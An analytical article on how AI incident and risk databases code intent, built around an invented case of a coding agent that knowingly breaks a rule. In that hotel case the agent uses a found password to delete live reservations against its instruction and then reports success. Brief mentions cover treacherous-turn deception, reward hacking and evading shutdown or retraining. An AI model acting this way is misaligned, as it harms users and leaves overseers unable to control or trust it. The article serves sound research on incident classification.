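# How AI risk and incident taxonomies code intent when a system acted deliberately

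## What is being coded, and why is a disobedient agent hard to code?

Artificial intelligence (AI) incident databases are public collections of reports about harm in which an AI system played a part. AI risk databases hold published statements about harm that AI might cause. Researchers label the entries in both by type of harm, industry, how autonomous the system was, and often whether the harm was intended. The intent label works well enough when a fraudster clones a voice or a car fails to detect a pedestrian, but it works badly when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) does something it was instructed not to do.

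### Reports and numbered incidents

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in November 2020. The database is modelled on the transport sector's record-keeping. According to its *About* page, developers need a repository of past failures to avoid repeating them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) put the database's size at more than 1,200 incidents.

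The AIID distinguishes reports from incidents. A report is a source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a company's disclosure. An incident is a numbered entry in which the editors summarise one event, and it can include many reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a regulator later opens an investigation, its notice becomes another report under the same incident number.

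An event must meet five criteria to receive a number. It must be specific, involve an identifiable AI system, have been caused at least partly by that system, include harm or a credible near miss, and have at least one source that supports the essentials. The editors apply a but-for test to causation, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Near misses count only when something outside the system prevented the harm. A dangerous robot that a worker unplugs qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't.

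An agent that ignores a rule without causing or nearly causing harm therefore normally falls outside the AIID. By contrast, reportable events under California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even where no harm has followed, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

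The AIID's editors record public allegations without adjudicating them. Atherton and McGregor advise the editors to leave speculative motives and their own interpretation of intent out of incident descriptions, which are usually about 500 characters long. Judgements about intent come from classification schemes that other people apply to the entries.

Hoffmann notes that one incident number can cover several harmful events that the press reported as a single story. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes the same point about entries whose titles describe a cluster. A share of incidents therefore only approximates a share of events, and it is an even weaker measure of the rate of harm in the world, because coverage depends on what journalists notice.

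### Risks are statements, incidents are events

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses different source material. Its compilers took more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks and, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* explains, linked each one to supporting quotations and page numbers. If, to take an invented example, one of those documents contains the sentence "an advanced system might resist being switched off", a coder has to decide what its authors present as the cause and whether they describe the result as intended. Nothing has happened yet, so there are no logs or witnesses to check the sentence against.

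Someone coding an incident works from press accounts of what a particular system did on a particular day. The accounts may be incomplete or contradictory, but something definite happened. "Intentional" in an incident database is therefore a claim about an event, whereas in a risk database it describes how a writer framed a possibility.

People nevertheless apply the MIT risk categories to incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID) includes them in its *List of taxonomies* for classifying incidents, and MIT runs a separate tracker that applies them to AIID reports. Sidhu and colleagues treat this use as an open problem. They ask whether taxonomies not designed for incidents can be adapted to them, and how to reconcile forward-looking categories with records of events that have already happened.

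### Taxonomies, codebooks and coders

A taxonomy is a fixed set of fields, each with its permitted values. For each record, a coder assigns one value, or code, to each field. The codebook contains the written definitions and rules that coders are meant to follow. For example, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes a field called "level of autonomy", with the values high, medium, low and unclear. Autonomy is high if no human takes part in executing the system's action, medium if the system makes a decision and a human oversees the resulting action, and low if the system offers advice and a human decides and acts. Two coders applying these rules to the same news story have a fair chance of choosing the same value.

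Three taxonomies supply most of the codes for intent:

- Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, published the MIT taxonomies, one of which, the causal taxonomy, has fields for entity, intent and timing.
- McGregor (2021), in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, credits CSETv0 to Zachary Arnold, Helen Toner, Alex Friedland, Alexandru Muscă and himself, with a changing group of students at Georgetown University filling in the codes.
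- Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built its second edition, CSETv1, on the harm framework that Hoffmann and Frase (2023) describe in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*.

Sidhu and colleagues found that none of the taxonomies the AIID hosts covers the full database. CSETv0 has 100 annotated incidents, and CSET's later work covered a little over 200.

The coders also differ. According to the AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *CSETv1 Charts* page, two annotators independently classify each incident for CSETv1, followed by peer review and random quality checks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a large language model to classify the raw AIID reports.

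The AI Incident Database (AIID) does not try to settle which taxonomy is right. McGregor argued that it should host several perspectives because reasonable parties will have good grounds for classifying the same incident differently. This policy is sensible when people differ in outlook, but it helps less when they disagree because a definition is loose. The *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) therefore sets the standard that definitions should be clear enough to resolve disputes over classification. Intent is hard to define that clearly, as one example shows.

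### An invented case

A hotel company asks a coding agent to update its booking software. The company keeps a test copy of its data for such work, and its instructions include the line "Do not touch the production database", meaning the live one that holds real reservations. The agent first writes a plan, which states that production is off limits and that all changes will go to the test copy.

The update then fails repeatedly because some old reservations in the live database do not fit the new format. The agent finds a password in a settings file and connects to the live database. It writes "remove the conflicting records, then rerun the update" and deletes several thousand reservations. The update now succeeds, and the agent reports that the task is complete. Guests who arrive the next morning have no rooms.

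This case easily passes the AIID's five tests. An entry in the house style might say that the company used an AI agent to update its software, that the agent reportedly deleted live reservations, and that guests lost their bookings. An editor could add that the company had forbidden this, since that is a fact about the event and not a guess about motive. But the editor doesn't have to include it in the 500 characters, and a coder who reads only the summary could easily miss that the agent disobeyed an instruction, which is what makes the case unusual.

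### Four questions inside one field

The agent performed the act by issuing the delete command, which no person approved. This does not fully settle who was responsible, because the company left a working password where the agent could access it, and the agent's developer sold a product that behaves this way. Atherton and McGregor warn that implicating a system in an incident does not make it solely responsible.

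As far as the record shows, nobody wanted the harm. The company wanted working software, and the agent's messages contain a plan for finishing the update and no sign that it meant to strand guests. Hoffmann sorts harm roughly by whether someone wanted it. Her intentional categories are misuse, attacks and systems built for harm, all of which require a person with a harmful purpose, so the hotel case would be classed as unintentional, most likely as an AI failure. She concedes that intentionality is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, and treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. Her spectrum covers developers and deployers, but not how an agent itself handles a prohibition.

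Whether the outcome was expected depends on whose expectation is meant and on which outcome. The company expected its reservations to survive. The agent's next step depended on the records being gone, so its plan included the deletion, though nothing in the incident record suggests that it also anticipated the scene at the front desk. The MIT definition of intent depends on whether an outcome was expected in pursuing a goal, so one coder can apply it to the agent's goal and choose "intentional" while another applies it to the company's goal and chooses "unintentional". CSETv0 defines expectation in terms of the people or entities responsible for the system, which points towards "accident".

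*Did the system register the instruction it broke?* Yes. It wrote the instruction into its own plan before acting.

The answers are therefore the agent, nobody, the agent (in part) and yes. A single field for intent has room for one value. Two coders can agree on every fact of the hotel case and still enter opposite codes, because each has silently picked a different question. Small changes to the story show that the questions really do come apart:

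| Version of the case | Who performed the act? | Who wanted the harm? | Who expected live records to go? | Did the agent register the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As told above | Agent | Nobody | Agent | Yes |
| The company never mentioned production | Agent | Nobody | Agent | There was no ban |
| The agent mistook the live database for the test copy | Agent | Nobody | Nobody | Yes, but it did not connect the ban with this command |
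| A resentful employee lifted the ban and ordered the deletion | Agent | Employee | Employee and agent | The ban no longer applied |
| The agent proposed the command and an employee ran it | Employee | Nobody | Employee and agent | Yes |

A field that codes who wanted the harm separates the resentful employee from the other four versions, which it groups together. A field that codes what the agent expected identifies the mistaken connection. Neither field distinguishes an agent that broke an explicit rule from one that was never given a rule, though the two cases need different remedies. The company needs to write better instructions in the second row, but in the first row it had already written the right instruction and the agent had repeated it back.

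### What counts as a knowing violation

A *knowing violation* is an incident in which the record indicates that an agent had access to an instruction or limit, registered it, and acted against it. Each of these three conditions needs its own evidence.

The instruction is available if it is in the text the agent was working from, such as the user's request or a project file the agent opened. A rule that managers only agreed on in a meeting doesn't count, and neither does one that had dropped out of the agent's working text before it acted. This can happen in long sessions because a language model processes only a limited amount of text at once. The agent registers the instruction if its output restates the rule, plans around it or asks for permission to depart from it. Output from before the act is better evidence than an apology afterwards, because a model confronted with a broken rule may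 fluently claim to have known about it all along.

The record must also show that the agent knew the rule applied to its act. In the third row of the table, the agent had been told of the ban, restated it and then broke it. But it had mistaken the live database for the test copy, so the case falls outside the definition.

"Registered" means only that the instruction appears in the agent's output or visibly shapes it, so coders don't have to decide whether machines have minds. Someone who thinks language models have beliefs and someone who thinks they merely continue text can read the same log and reach the same verdict, much as two auditors can agree that a clerk initialled a spending limit and then exceeded it without agreeing on what he was thinking.

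The test depends on the log. Sidhu and colleagues say that monitoring should preserve, among other things, agents' actions and changes to their tasks or permissions. They also describe a framework for agent incidents in which investigators use activity logs to work out whether, for instance, the agent misinterpreted a request. In the hotel case, the restated rule makes it hard to argue that the agent misread it. If a coder had only a news story about lost bookings, without the agent's messages, they could no longer tell the first three rows of the table apart. The right entry for a knowing violation would then be "undetermined", since entering "accident" would go beyond the evidence.

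## What does the MIT taxonomy mean by entity and intent?

Slattery and colleagues built the MIT causal taxonomy by adapting an older framework. They tried it on a sample of their risks and changed it until it could classify the rest. This method, called best-fit framework synthesis, is quicker than starting from nothing, but they acknowledge that it also carries over the older framework's perspective. That framework dealt with how AI systems become dangerous, and its "on purpose" category covered only human actions.

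### Yampolskiy's pathways to dangerous AI

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015; the MIT team cites the version published in 2016) classifies the ways an AI system can become hazardous by stage and cause. The two stages are before and after deployment. Three of the four causes are external to the system ("on purpose", "by mistake" and "environment"), and the fourth, "independently", is internal. Combining the stages and causes gives eight paths, lettered a to h.

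"On purpose" covers people who deliberately make a system dangerous, such as a malware author or a hacker who flips a sign in a medical system's objective so that the system maximises cancer cases. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), which restates the scheme, describes this category as the deliberate actions of "not-so-ethical people". "By mistake" covers bugs and badly chosen goals. "Environment" covers unusual events such as a cosmic ray altering one crucial bit. "Independently" covers self-modification, and Yampolskiy mostly had in mind an AI that rewrites itself to become more intelligent.

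A disobedient system could fit several of these categories. A self-improving AI that stops following its built-in rules and pursues its own goals is on path g (independently, before deployment). One that acts harmless for years, passes every test and waits for a chance to take over, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", is on path h (independently, after deployment). But a system that resists being switched off because its designers failed to make it cooperative is on path c (a mistake before deployment). Yampolskiy concedes that most of the problems he lists would fit more than one category.

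The hotel agent that deleted live reservations had not modified itself, so it falls outside his definition of an internal cause. It belongs under "by mistake", after deployment, near the systems that misinterpret a command. That placement is reasonable because he was sorting dangerous systems by origin, including whether someone built the danger in, rather than by whether a system knowingly broke a rule on a particular occasion.

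### The starting table

Slattery and colleagues chose Yampolskiy's framework because it was simple, comprehensive and widely cited, and defined its categories well enough to use. An appendix to the 2025 version of their paper shows how they turned it into a coding scheme. They split its causes into two fields, "cause" and "intent", and kept timing as a third. Cause could be internal to the AI system, external, both or unclear. Intent could be intentional, unintentional, both, environmental or unclear.

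The question attached to the intent field was whether the risk arose from the intention of the AI system, of an external actor, or from something else. At this stage, then, the system's own intention was explicitly a candidate. The team then translated Yampolskiy's headings into the new fields as follows (the examples are his, and the stage makes no difference to the first two codes):

| Yampolskiy's heading | Example | Cause | Intent |
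|---|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A hacker corrupts a safe system | External | Intentional |
| By mistake | Designers give the system a misaligned goal | External | Unintentional |
| Environment | A cosmic ray flips a bit | External | Environmental |
| Independently | An AI pretends to be benign until it can take over | Internal | Unintentional |

In the last row, the path for the treacherous turn translates to "unintentional", even though the AI deliberately fools its testers for years while waiting to seize control. The most sensible explanation is that the label referred to people, since nobody meant the system to turn out like this. But the field's question also covered the AI system's intention, and by that standard the treacherous turn is intentional, which contradicts the translation.

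The scheme still allowed for intentional action by an AI. The team was translating broad headings rather than individual risks, and a coder could still combine "internal" with "intentional". Coders using the finished taxonomy do sometimes pair "AI" with "intentional", but the appendix has no example of the combination. Its example of an internal cause is an AI that gains self-awareness or improves itself beyond human level, and its example of an intentional risk is an AI that someone deliberately designs to be biased.

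### Three rounds of revision

Three of the authors tried the starting table on a set of risks. They found the field "cause" too broad, because intent and timing also seemed to be parts of a cause. In practice they had been recording the main actor in each description, so they proposed renaming the field "actor", with separate values for AI, human, other and ambiguous. "Other" was for risks that concerned something else, such as aliens, which one source document discussed. They also replaced "unclear" with "ambiguous" throughout, because a coder could too easily confuse "unclear" with "unintentional".

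The same round moved "environmental" out of the intent field and made it a type of actor. Coders had used it only to record that a risk had no actor, and they could have coded all of those risks as unintentional. The change simplified the field, but "unintentional" now covered both the unexpected and unwelcome results of someone pursuing a goal and events like the cosmic ray, which did not result from anyone's plans.

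In the next round, two authors coded another set and cut each field to two main values plus "other". They merged the separate values for mixed and ambiguous cases into "other", reasoning that most of the clearly described risks involved either an AI or a human, and arose either before or after deployment.

Four experts and potential users then reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" conflated AI agents with AI tools, arguing that people use guns to kill, but a gun is not an actor. The team changed "actor" to "entity". Two coders also reported that the definitions of intentionality were underspecified. The original had defined an intentional risk as one due to intentional action, so the team wrote more detailed and less circular definitions.

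These last two changes are hard to apply together, because the word "entity" includes tools, while the new definition of intent depends on the pursuit of a goal. A face-recognition system has no goal in the relevant sense, so if a coder enters "AI, unintentional" for its errors, the goal must belong to the people who built or used it. But when an agent plans its own steps, its messages can contain a goal and a prediction of what each step will do. A coder may therefore need to consider people's goals for one AI system and the system's goals for another, and the definitions include no rule for when to switch.

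### Whose goal, and whose expectation?

In the finished taxonomy, the entity code depends on whether a human or an AI system made the "decision or action" that causes the risk. A risk is intentional if it occurs "due to an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and unintentional if the outcome was unexpected. The methods section of the 2025 version is slightly more specific, referring to "an entity pursuing a goal", but Slattery and colleagues don't say whether this must be the same entity that the coder records under the entity code.

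Intent is most naturally read as the intent of whichever entity the coder enters, so "AI, intentional" would mean that the system pursued a goal and got a result it expected. The paper's own example of an intentional risk, an AI "intentionally programmed to act deceptively or to exhibit bias", doesn't settle whether this reading is correct. The intention there belongs to the programmers, so the example fits if the coder enters "human" as the entity, since the team counts intentional malicious design among human actions.

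Suppose, though, that a source document contains the sentence "The chatbot deceives customers, as its developers designed it to." A coder could reasonably enter "AI", because the chatbot does the deceiving, and "intentional", because the developers wanted it to. A system that deceived its own developers to avoid retraining would get the same two codes. A search of the repository for AI systems that act intentionally will therefore return both kinds of risk unless coders consistently applied the same-entity reading, which the published definitions do not require.

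*Astra* (2026), a taxonomy for assessing AI safety risks, also has fields for timing, entity and intent, but it avoids some of this trouble by linking intentional harm to people. It names the end user as the responsible entity when harm results from intentional human action, such as making deepfakes, and the AI system when the failure is intrinsic to the design. Its example of intentional harm is state-sponsored disinformation. It gives coders no guidance on an AI system that acts deliberately against its user's instructions.

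The word "expected" causes a separate problem, because people often expect results they do not want. In the starting table, side effects counted as unintentional. Under the final wording, a foreseen side effect is an expected outcome, so it should count as intentional. For example, a company that trains a large model knows that training will use a lot of electricity, although that isn't why it trains the model. Yet Slattery and colleagues also describe unintentional risks as "unintended consequences", which would make the electricity use unintentional. Their coders marked most environmental-harm risks as unintentional. The coders may have considered what somebody wanted, or followed how the source documents described the harm.

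The MIT taxonomy also sets no threshold for how confident the expectation must be. Suppose an agent writes that a command "might affect live data", then runs it and damages the data. The agent recognized that damage was possible but did not predict it. A lawyer might call a person who did this reckless, but the MIT field offers only "intentional", "unintentional" and "other".

The paper also words its definition of "intentional" in two ways, which makes incidents harder to code. In the table of definitions, the risk occurs *due to* an expected outcome, but in the accompanying text it occurs *as* an expected outcome. The difference matters whenever an agent expects an intermediate step but not the harm that follows. The hotel guests lost their rooms due to a deletion that the agent expected, which suggests "intentional" under the first wording. But there is no sign that the agent expected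 the guests to lose their rooms, which suggests "unintentional" under the second.

A revised definition could fix all of these problems by specifying the entity, the outcome and the level of confidence. It still wouldn't identify a knowing violation, because none of the three fields depends on whether anyone had prohibited the act.

### Coding what the author wrote

Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as it was presented in its source and tried not to add their own interpretations, which limits what any of these codes can mean. They took this principle from grounded theory, a qualitative research method in which categories come from close reading of the material. Fitting dozens of frameworks into one borrowed scheme was also bound to distort some of them, so they stayed close to the original wording to limit the distortion.

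The examples in the starting table show that the code for intent can depend on a single word, even when the system described might be the same. If an author writes that someone could *deliberately* design an AI to be biased against a group, the risk is coded as intentional. If the author writes that a system trained on incomplete data may *accidentally* be biased, it is coded as unintentional. If the author writes only that AI may have an unfair bias, the risk is coded as "both" in the starting table and would be "other" in the final taxonomy.

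Grammar affects the entity code in a similar way. In the limitations section, the team notes that some authors probably meant to hold developers responsible for biased systems but wrote phrases such as "the model generates…". Coders entered "AI" because the AI system was the subject of the sentence. A high share of risks coded "AI" is therefore partly evidence of how researchers write. In the 2026 version, the team calls the causal taxonomy a description of how existing frameworks attribute the sources of risk. In the 2025 version, they point out that many risks presented as being about AI can only be reduced if a person does something differently.

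The rule makes sense for a literature review, because reviewers who corrected every author's view of causation would have produced their own theory of AI risk. It is harder to apply to incidents, where several people may present the same event differently. For example, a company might present the hotel deletion as the agent's error, while a reporter presents it as the company's failure to secure a password. The AI Incident Database's page for the MIT taxonomy, which is marked as provisional, has no rule for deciding whose account to follow. It keeps the wording written for risks, so the entity field concerns what "is presented as the main cause of the risk".

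### When deployment begins

The timing field is less obviously relevant to disobedient agents. A risk is "pre-deployment" if it arises before the system is in use and "post-deployment" if it arises afterwards. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so Slattery and colleagues took it to mean that end users, not just developers, are using the product.

Agents also break rules during safety tests and while developers use them internally. Under the MIT rule, such an event counts as pre-deployment if the public does not yet have access to the model, even if the agent damages a computer outside the test environment. The code correctly indicates that the model had not been released, but readers could easily take it to mean that the event was confined to a laboratory.

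The MIT rule departs from the framework it came from. Yampolskiy considers an unsafe AI that researchers keep in a secure laboratory and never plan to deploy, until outsiders help it escape. He lists this under post-deployment dangers. On the MIT reading, it would be pre-deployment because no end user has ever used the product. It also isn't clear which value applies when a developer tests a model that is already on sale, because the product has end users but none of them is involved in the test.

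Yampolskiy called the boundary very blurry for self-improving systems and suggested dividing their history at the point where they reach human-level intelligence or beyond. Slattery and colleagues don't think it is sharp either, and write in the 2026 version that developers now release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. *Astra* has separate stages for development, deployment and usage. These help classify a model that customers misuse, but none obviously fits a model that misbehaves during testing.

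### "Other", and what changed in 2026

Coders give each risk exactly one value in each field. In the causal taxonomy, they code a risk as "other" if it fits more than one value, whereas for types of harm they choose the most relevant one. For intent, "other" covers risks whose descriptions don't state intent and risks that could arise either intentionally or unintentionally. For example, an AI system might infringe people's privacy, by design or by accident, through the data it collects or the conclusions it draws.

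The hotel case is mixed in a different sense, because the agent expected the deletion and the company did not. The instructions for "other" cover a risk that might happen in two ways, not a single event that two parties saw differently. A cautious coder might still choose "other", but someone reading the database later couldn't tell this entry from one where the source didn't state the intent.

The repository grew between the two versions of the paper. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports nine new frameworks and about 200 new risk categories. However, in the version published in *Patterns* in March 2026, Slattery and colleagues kept the wording of the table's definitions of "human", "AI", "intentional" and "unintentional", and of "other" in the intent field, so the question of whose goal counts remains unresolved.

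They did change "other" in the remaining two fields, timing and entity. For timing, it now explicitly includes risks that span both phases, which coders were already supposed to put there. The entity definition changed more. "Other" used to mean some other reason or an ambiguous one, and it now also covers risks that arise from interaction between humans and AI "rather than either agent alone". The share of risks with this code rose only from 20% to 21%, so the new wording probably describes existing codes more than it changed them. The team adds that the frameworks they reviewed rarely explain how such interactions produce harm.

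The new wording makes "other" a much more plausible code for a disobedient agent. A coder could fairly call the hotel deletion an interaction, since the agent used a password that the company had left accessible. But coding it as "other" would not record that the agent issued the command. Under the older wording, the coder would have been more likely to choose "AI", which does record this. Both wordings are still in circulation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's website has the older short definition of "other", and the AI Incident Database has the older long one, in which the main entity is neither a human nor an AI, or is ambiguous. Two coders who each follow an official definition could therefore enter different entities for the same deletion.

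## How often is an AI system coded as acting intentionally?

People have used the MIT definitions to code a large set of risks from documents about AI risk, and a large language model has used them to code a large set of incident reports. In both sets, a disobedient agent would most naturally be coded as "AI, intentional", meaning that the system caused the outcome and the outcome was expected. This combination is uncommon in the documents, where it applies mostly to risks about systems with their own aims or dangerous abilities. It is more common among the incidents, but at most a very small share of those incidents are also labelled as involving misaligned goals.

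### The risk literature

The 2025 version of the MIT paper covers 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Slattery and colleagues could apply the causal taxonomy to 86% of them, or roughly 1,390. They entered AI as the entity for 41% of these risks, humans for 39% and "other" for 20%. Intent divides almost evenly, with 34% intentional, 35% unintentional and 31% "other". (The paper's running text gives some of these figures a point lower than its table does.)

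Those totals treat each field separately, so they can't show how often the AI code and the intentional code occur together. A cross-table in the paper does. For risks that arise after deployment, which make up 62% of the total, it gives these shares of all risks:

| Entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 18% | 5% | 3% |
| AI | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| Other | 2% | 2% | 4% |

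The two largest cells match a familiar division of AI risk into people misusing a working system and systems failing on their own. The cell for AI that causes harm on purpose is much smaller, at 5%.

That 5% understates the share of risks coded "AI" and "intentional" a little, because many authors don't specify when a risk arises. Another 3% of risks have both codes but no clear stage, and the pre-deployment share is below 2%, too small for Slattery and colleagues to print a figure. In total, roughly 8% to 10% of the risks have both codes. This is about a fifth of the risks coded "AI", whereas about three fifths of the risks coded "human" are intentional.

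Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks into 24 subdomains, and those coded "AI, intentional" are heavily concentrated in two of them. In "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", 49% of risks are "AI, intentional" and 7% are "AI, unintentional". In "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to do their job reliably, the figures are 4% and 48%. The highest share of "AI, intentional" risks, 67%, is in "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", such as deception or skill at hacking. Multiplying each subdomain's share of the repository by the share of its risks coded "AI, intentional" suggests that the subdomains for misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities contain around two thirds of all "AI, intentional" risks.

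Someone who searches the literature for "AI, intentional" will mostly find the risks they expect. Dangerous capabilities are a partial exception. That subdomain includes abilities that developers build in deliberately and abilities that criminals direct, so some of the intention may belong to people. The search would also miss about half of the risks about AI pursuing its own goals, because 13% are coded as unintentional and 36% as "other". These risks include reward hacking, where a system scores well on its training objective without doing what its designers wanted. An author can describe this either as the system gaming its objective or as a mistake in training.

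### How a language model came to code the incidents

Simon Mylius built the incident classifier while he was a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), he argued for automating the work because the volume of incident reports could outgrow what people can read, and because software can reclassify old incidents whenever someone introduces or revises a taxonomy, which makes datasets with different histories comparable.

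Mylius's tool called the latest version of Claude Sonnet, a commercial language model, twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarised the reports, identified the harms, and assigned the domain, subdomain and causal codes. In the second, it rated the severity of the harms using only structured information about them, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong severity ratings. The model still assigned the causal codes in the same call in which it read the reports, including any framing by journalists.

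The published description includes no rule requiring the intent code to refer to the entity the model has just recorded. But the tool generates and stores a short justification for every classification so that people can trace errors.

Mylius called the project a proof of concept and advised readers to treat its patterns as illustrative. The AIID nevertheless displays the codes on its incident pages, under the label "Machine-Classified". The project continues as MIT's AI Incident Tracker, and a company called Arcola AI now runs the pipeline.

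### The totals for 988 incidents

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page had counts for 988 incidents. Set beside the codes from the literature, they look like this:

| Field and code | Risks in the literature | Incidents in the AIID |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 41% | 71% (699) |
| Entity: human | 39% | 28% (281) |
| Entity: other | 20% | 1% (8) |
| Intent: intentional | 34% | 42% (416) |
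| Intent: unintentional | 35% | 57% (560) |
| Intent: other | 31% | 1% (12) |
| Timing: post-deployment | 62% | 97% (958) |

The most obvious difference is that "other" nearly disappears. Some decline is expected because incidents are definite events. But this field depends on what somebody expected, which a news story may not reveal, so 12 unclear cases out of 988 is very few. The classifier seems to have been biased toward definite answers.

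The subject matter differs as well. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared an earlier edition of the MIT repository with 869 AIID incidents, using a separate language-model classification run three times per incident. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, although researchers had given both comparatively little attention. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms depend on human behaviour that researchers find hard to predict. Their comparison did not cover entity or intent, but it helps explain why the intentional share is higher among incidents, because scams and other malicious uses are intentional.

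The domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations" accounts for 26% of the risks in the literature and 26% of the incidents, but its subdomains are distributed differently in the two sources. In the literature, lack of capability makes up about a third of the domain, less than misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities combined. Among the incidents, it accounts for 253 of the domain's 261 entries.

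### At least 127 incidents are "AI, intentional"

The AIID publishes a total for each code but no cross-table of entity and intent. The totals still set a minimum for the overlap. The classifier marked 416 incidents as intentional. Only 281 incidents have the human code, so at most 281 of the intentional ones can be human, and at most 8 can have "other" as their entity. The rest must have the AI code:

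416 − 281 − 8 = 127

The minimum of 127 "AI, intentional" incidents is 13% of the incidents, compared with 8% to 10% of the risks in the literature. The true number is probably higher, because the minimum assumes that all 289 incidents with a human or "other" entity were intentional. People often cause harm with AI by accident, for instance by trusting a system too much. Each accidental case among the 289 raises the minimum by one. If a tenth of the human cases were accidental, it would rise to 155.

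The subdomain counts are hard to reconcile with reading all 127 incidents coded "AI, intentional" as AI systems doing harm on purpose. Of the 261 incidents in the system-safety domain, all but 8 are classed under lack of capability. Those 8 are the combined total for misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities, lack of transparency and AI welfare. Even if all 8 concerned misaligned goals or dangerous capabilities and were coded "AI, intentional", at least 119 incidents with those codes would concern something else.

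The figure of 119 depends on the classifier having always paired each subdomain with the domain it belongs to. If it sometimes combined the "malicious actors" domain with the subdomain for misaligned goals, the limit of 8 would not hold. The published totals contain no sign of such mismatches, but they aren't enough to rule them out.

The 8 is also an upper limit only on how many incidents the classifier could have labelled as an AI pursuing its own goals. More agents than that may have knowingly broken a rule, because a coder could easily file an incident like the hotel deletion under the lack-of-capability subdomain, which covers systems that fail to fulfil their intended purpose.

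### Whose intention is it?

One explanation for the 119 "AI, intentional" incidents is that the entity code refers to the machine and the intent code to the person using it. The AIID's definitions make this easy to do, because the AI code includes "generating harmful content" and the human code includes improper use of AI systems. A scam with a deepfake video fits both. If the classifier enters "AI" because software generated the face and "intentional" because the scammer wanted the money, the incident is coded "AI, intentional" even though only the scammer had any intent.

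Slattery and colleagues' coders marked 75% of the literature's risks of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation as "human, intentional" and practically none as "AI, intentional". Their figures also allow a rough test of whether subject matter could explain the 127 incidents that the classifier coded as "AI, intentional". If the classifier had used that code as often within each subdomain as the human coders did, it would have applied it to about 10 of the 253 incidents of lack of capability, about 7 of the 84 on disinformation, surveillance and influence, and almost none of the 193 on fraud. The total would be only about 40, even using the highest rate from the literature wherever the AIID's totals don't reveal the subdomain.

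The actual number is at least three times that. Incidents may differ from risk statements on the same subject, but it seems more likely that the classifier combined the two codes in a way the human coders mostly avoided. We can't tell from this comparison alone whose intention the classifier was coding.

The totals also don't show that scams account for the "AI, intentional" incidents. The classifier may have coded nearly all scams as human, in which case these incidents are elsewhere. The counts allow for this, since there are 416 intentional incidents, 133 more than in the entire malicious-actors domain (283). One example might be a shop installing face recognition that then excludes certain customers, as the shop intended. The code "AI, intentional" would again combine the system's decision with the intent of the people using it.

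At least one record contains this kind of split, although it is coded as unintentional. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* concerns Tesla's factory robots. Tesla was falling 500 short of its goal of 2,500 Model 3 cars a week, and had to borrow Panasonic employees to help assemble batteries by hand. The classifier coded the incident as "AI", "unintentional" and "lack of capability or robustness". The robots are therefore the entity, but the only goal in the incident's description is Tesla's production target, so the unmet expectation is the company's.

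In this case even the entity code is debatable. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called the excessive automation a mistake and added, "To be precise, my mistake." A note in the CSETv1 annotation of the same incident attributes the delay and losses to management's misallocation of resources rather than the robots' performance. A coder who followed either account would have entered "human" for the entity.

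One record shows only that the classifier sometimes takes the entity from one party and the goal from another. To find out how often this happens among the "AI, intentional" incidents, someone would have to read a sample of them with their stored justifications and count how many refer to a person's purpose and how many to something the system planned. The tracker's charts can be filtered by both entity and intent, so the incidents should be easy to find. Until someone does this count, "at least 127" is only the number of incidents coded as both "AI" and "intentional", and the share that involves deliberate action by a machine is unknown.

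### The tracker's larger count

The 988 incidents are only part of the database. Atherton (2026) reported in *AI Incident Roundup* that the editors added 148 incident numbers between May and July 2026, bringing the sequence to 1,618. The intent totals on the AI Incident Database site were the same in August as in July, so the MIT codes there evidently do not update with each new batch.

The AIID doesn't list which incidents make up the 988. Rao and colleagues counted 869 in the whole database in January 2025, and Mylius announced his classifier that April, so the set probably dates from around then. If so, it leaves out more than a year of new entries, and the tiny number of incidents classified outside "lack of capability" would partly reflect what AI systems could do, and what journalists were reporting, before the spring of 2025.

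The tracker covers many more incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number at 1,600, close to the full database. It reports that about half are intentional, up from 42% in the AIID's older set, and that malicious actors are the largest domain.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative gave exact figures for an earlier edition of the tracker, in which it put the intentional share at 51%. The malicious-actors domain accounted for 426 incidents, or 35%, which implies a total of about 1,200. Of those 426, 329 were fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. System safety accounted for 22% of all incidents. Among incidents from 2025, 57% were in the malicious-actors domain.

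None of these summaries includes a total for the entity code, so they can't be used to update the 127 calculation. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of intentional incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and so did the share with a human entity. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. A rise in deepfake fraud would produce this pattern, so it gives no reason to think that machines are behind the increase in intentional harm. Deliberate action by agents could also have increased by a smaller amount, since a few dozen such cases would barely change a total dominated by scams.

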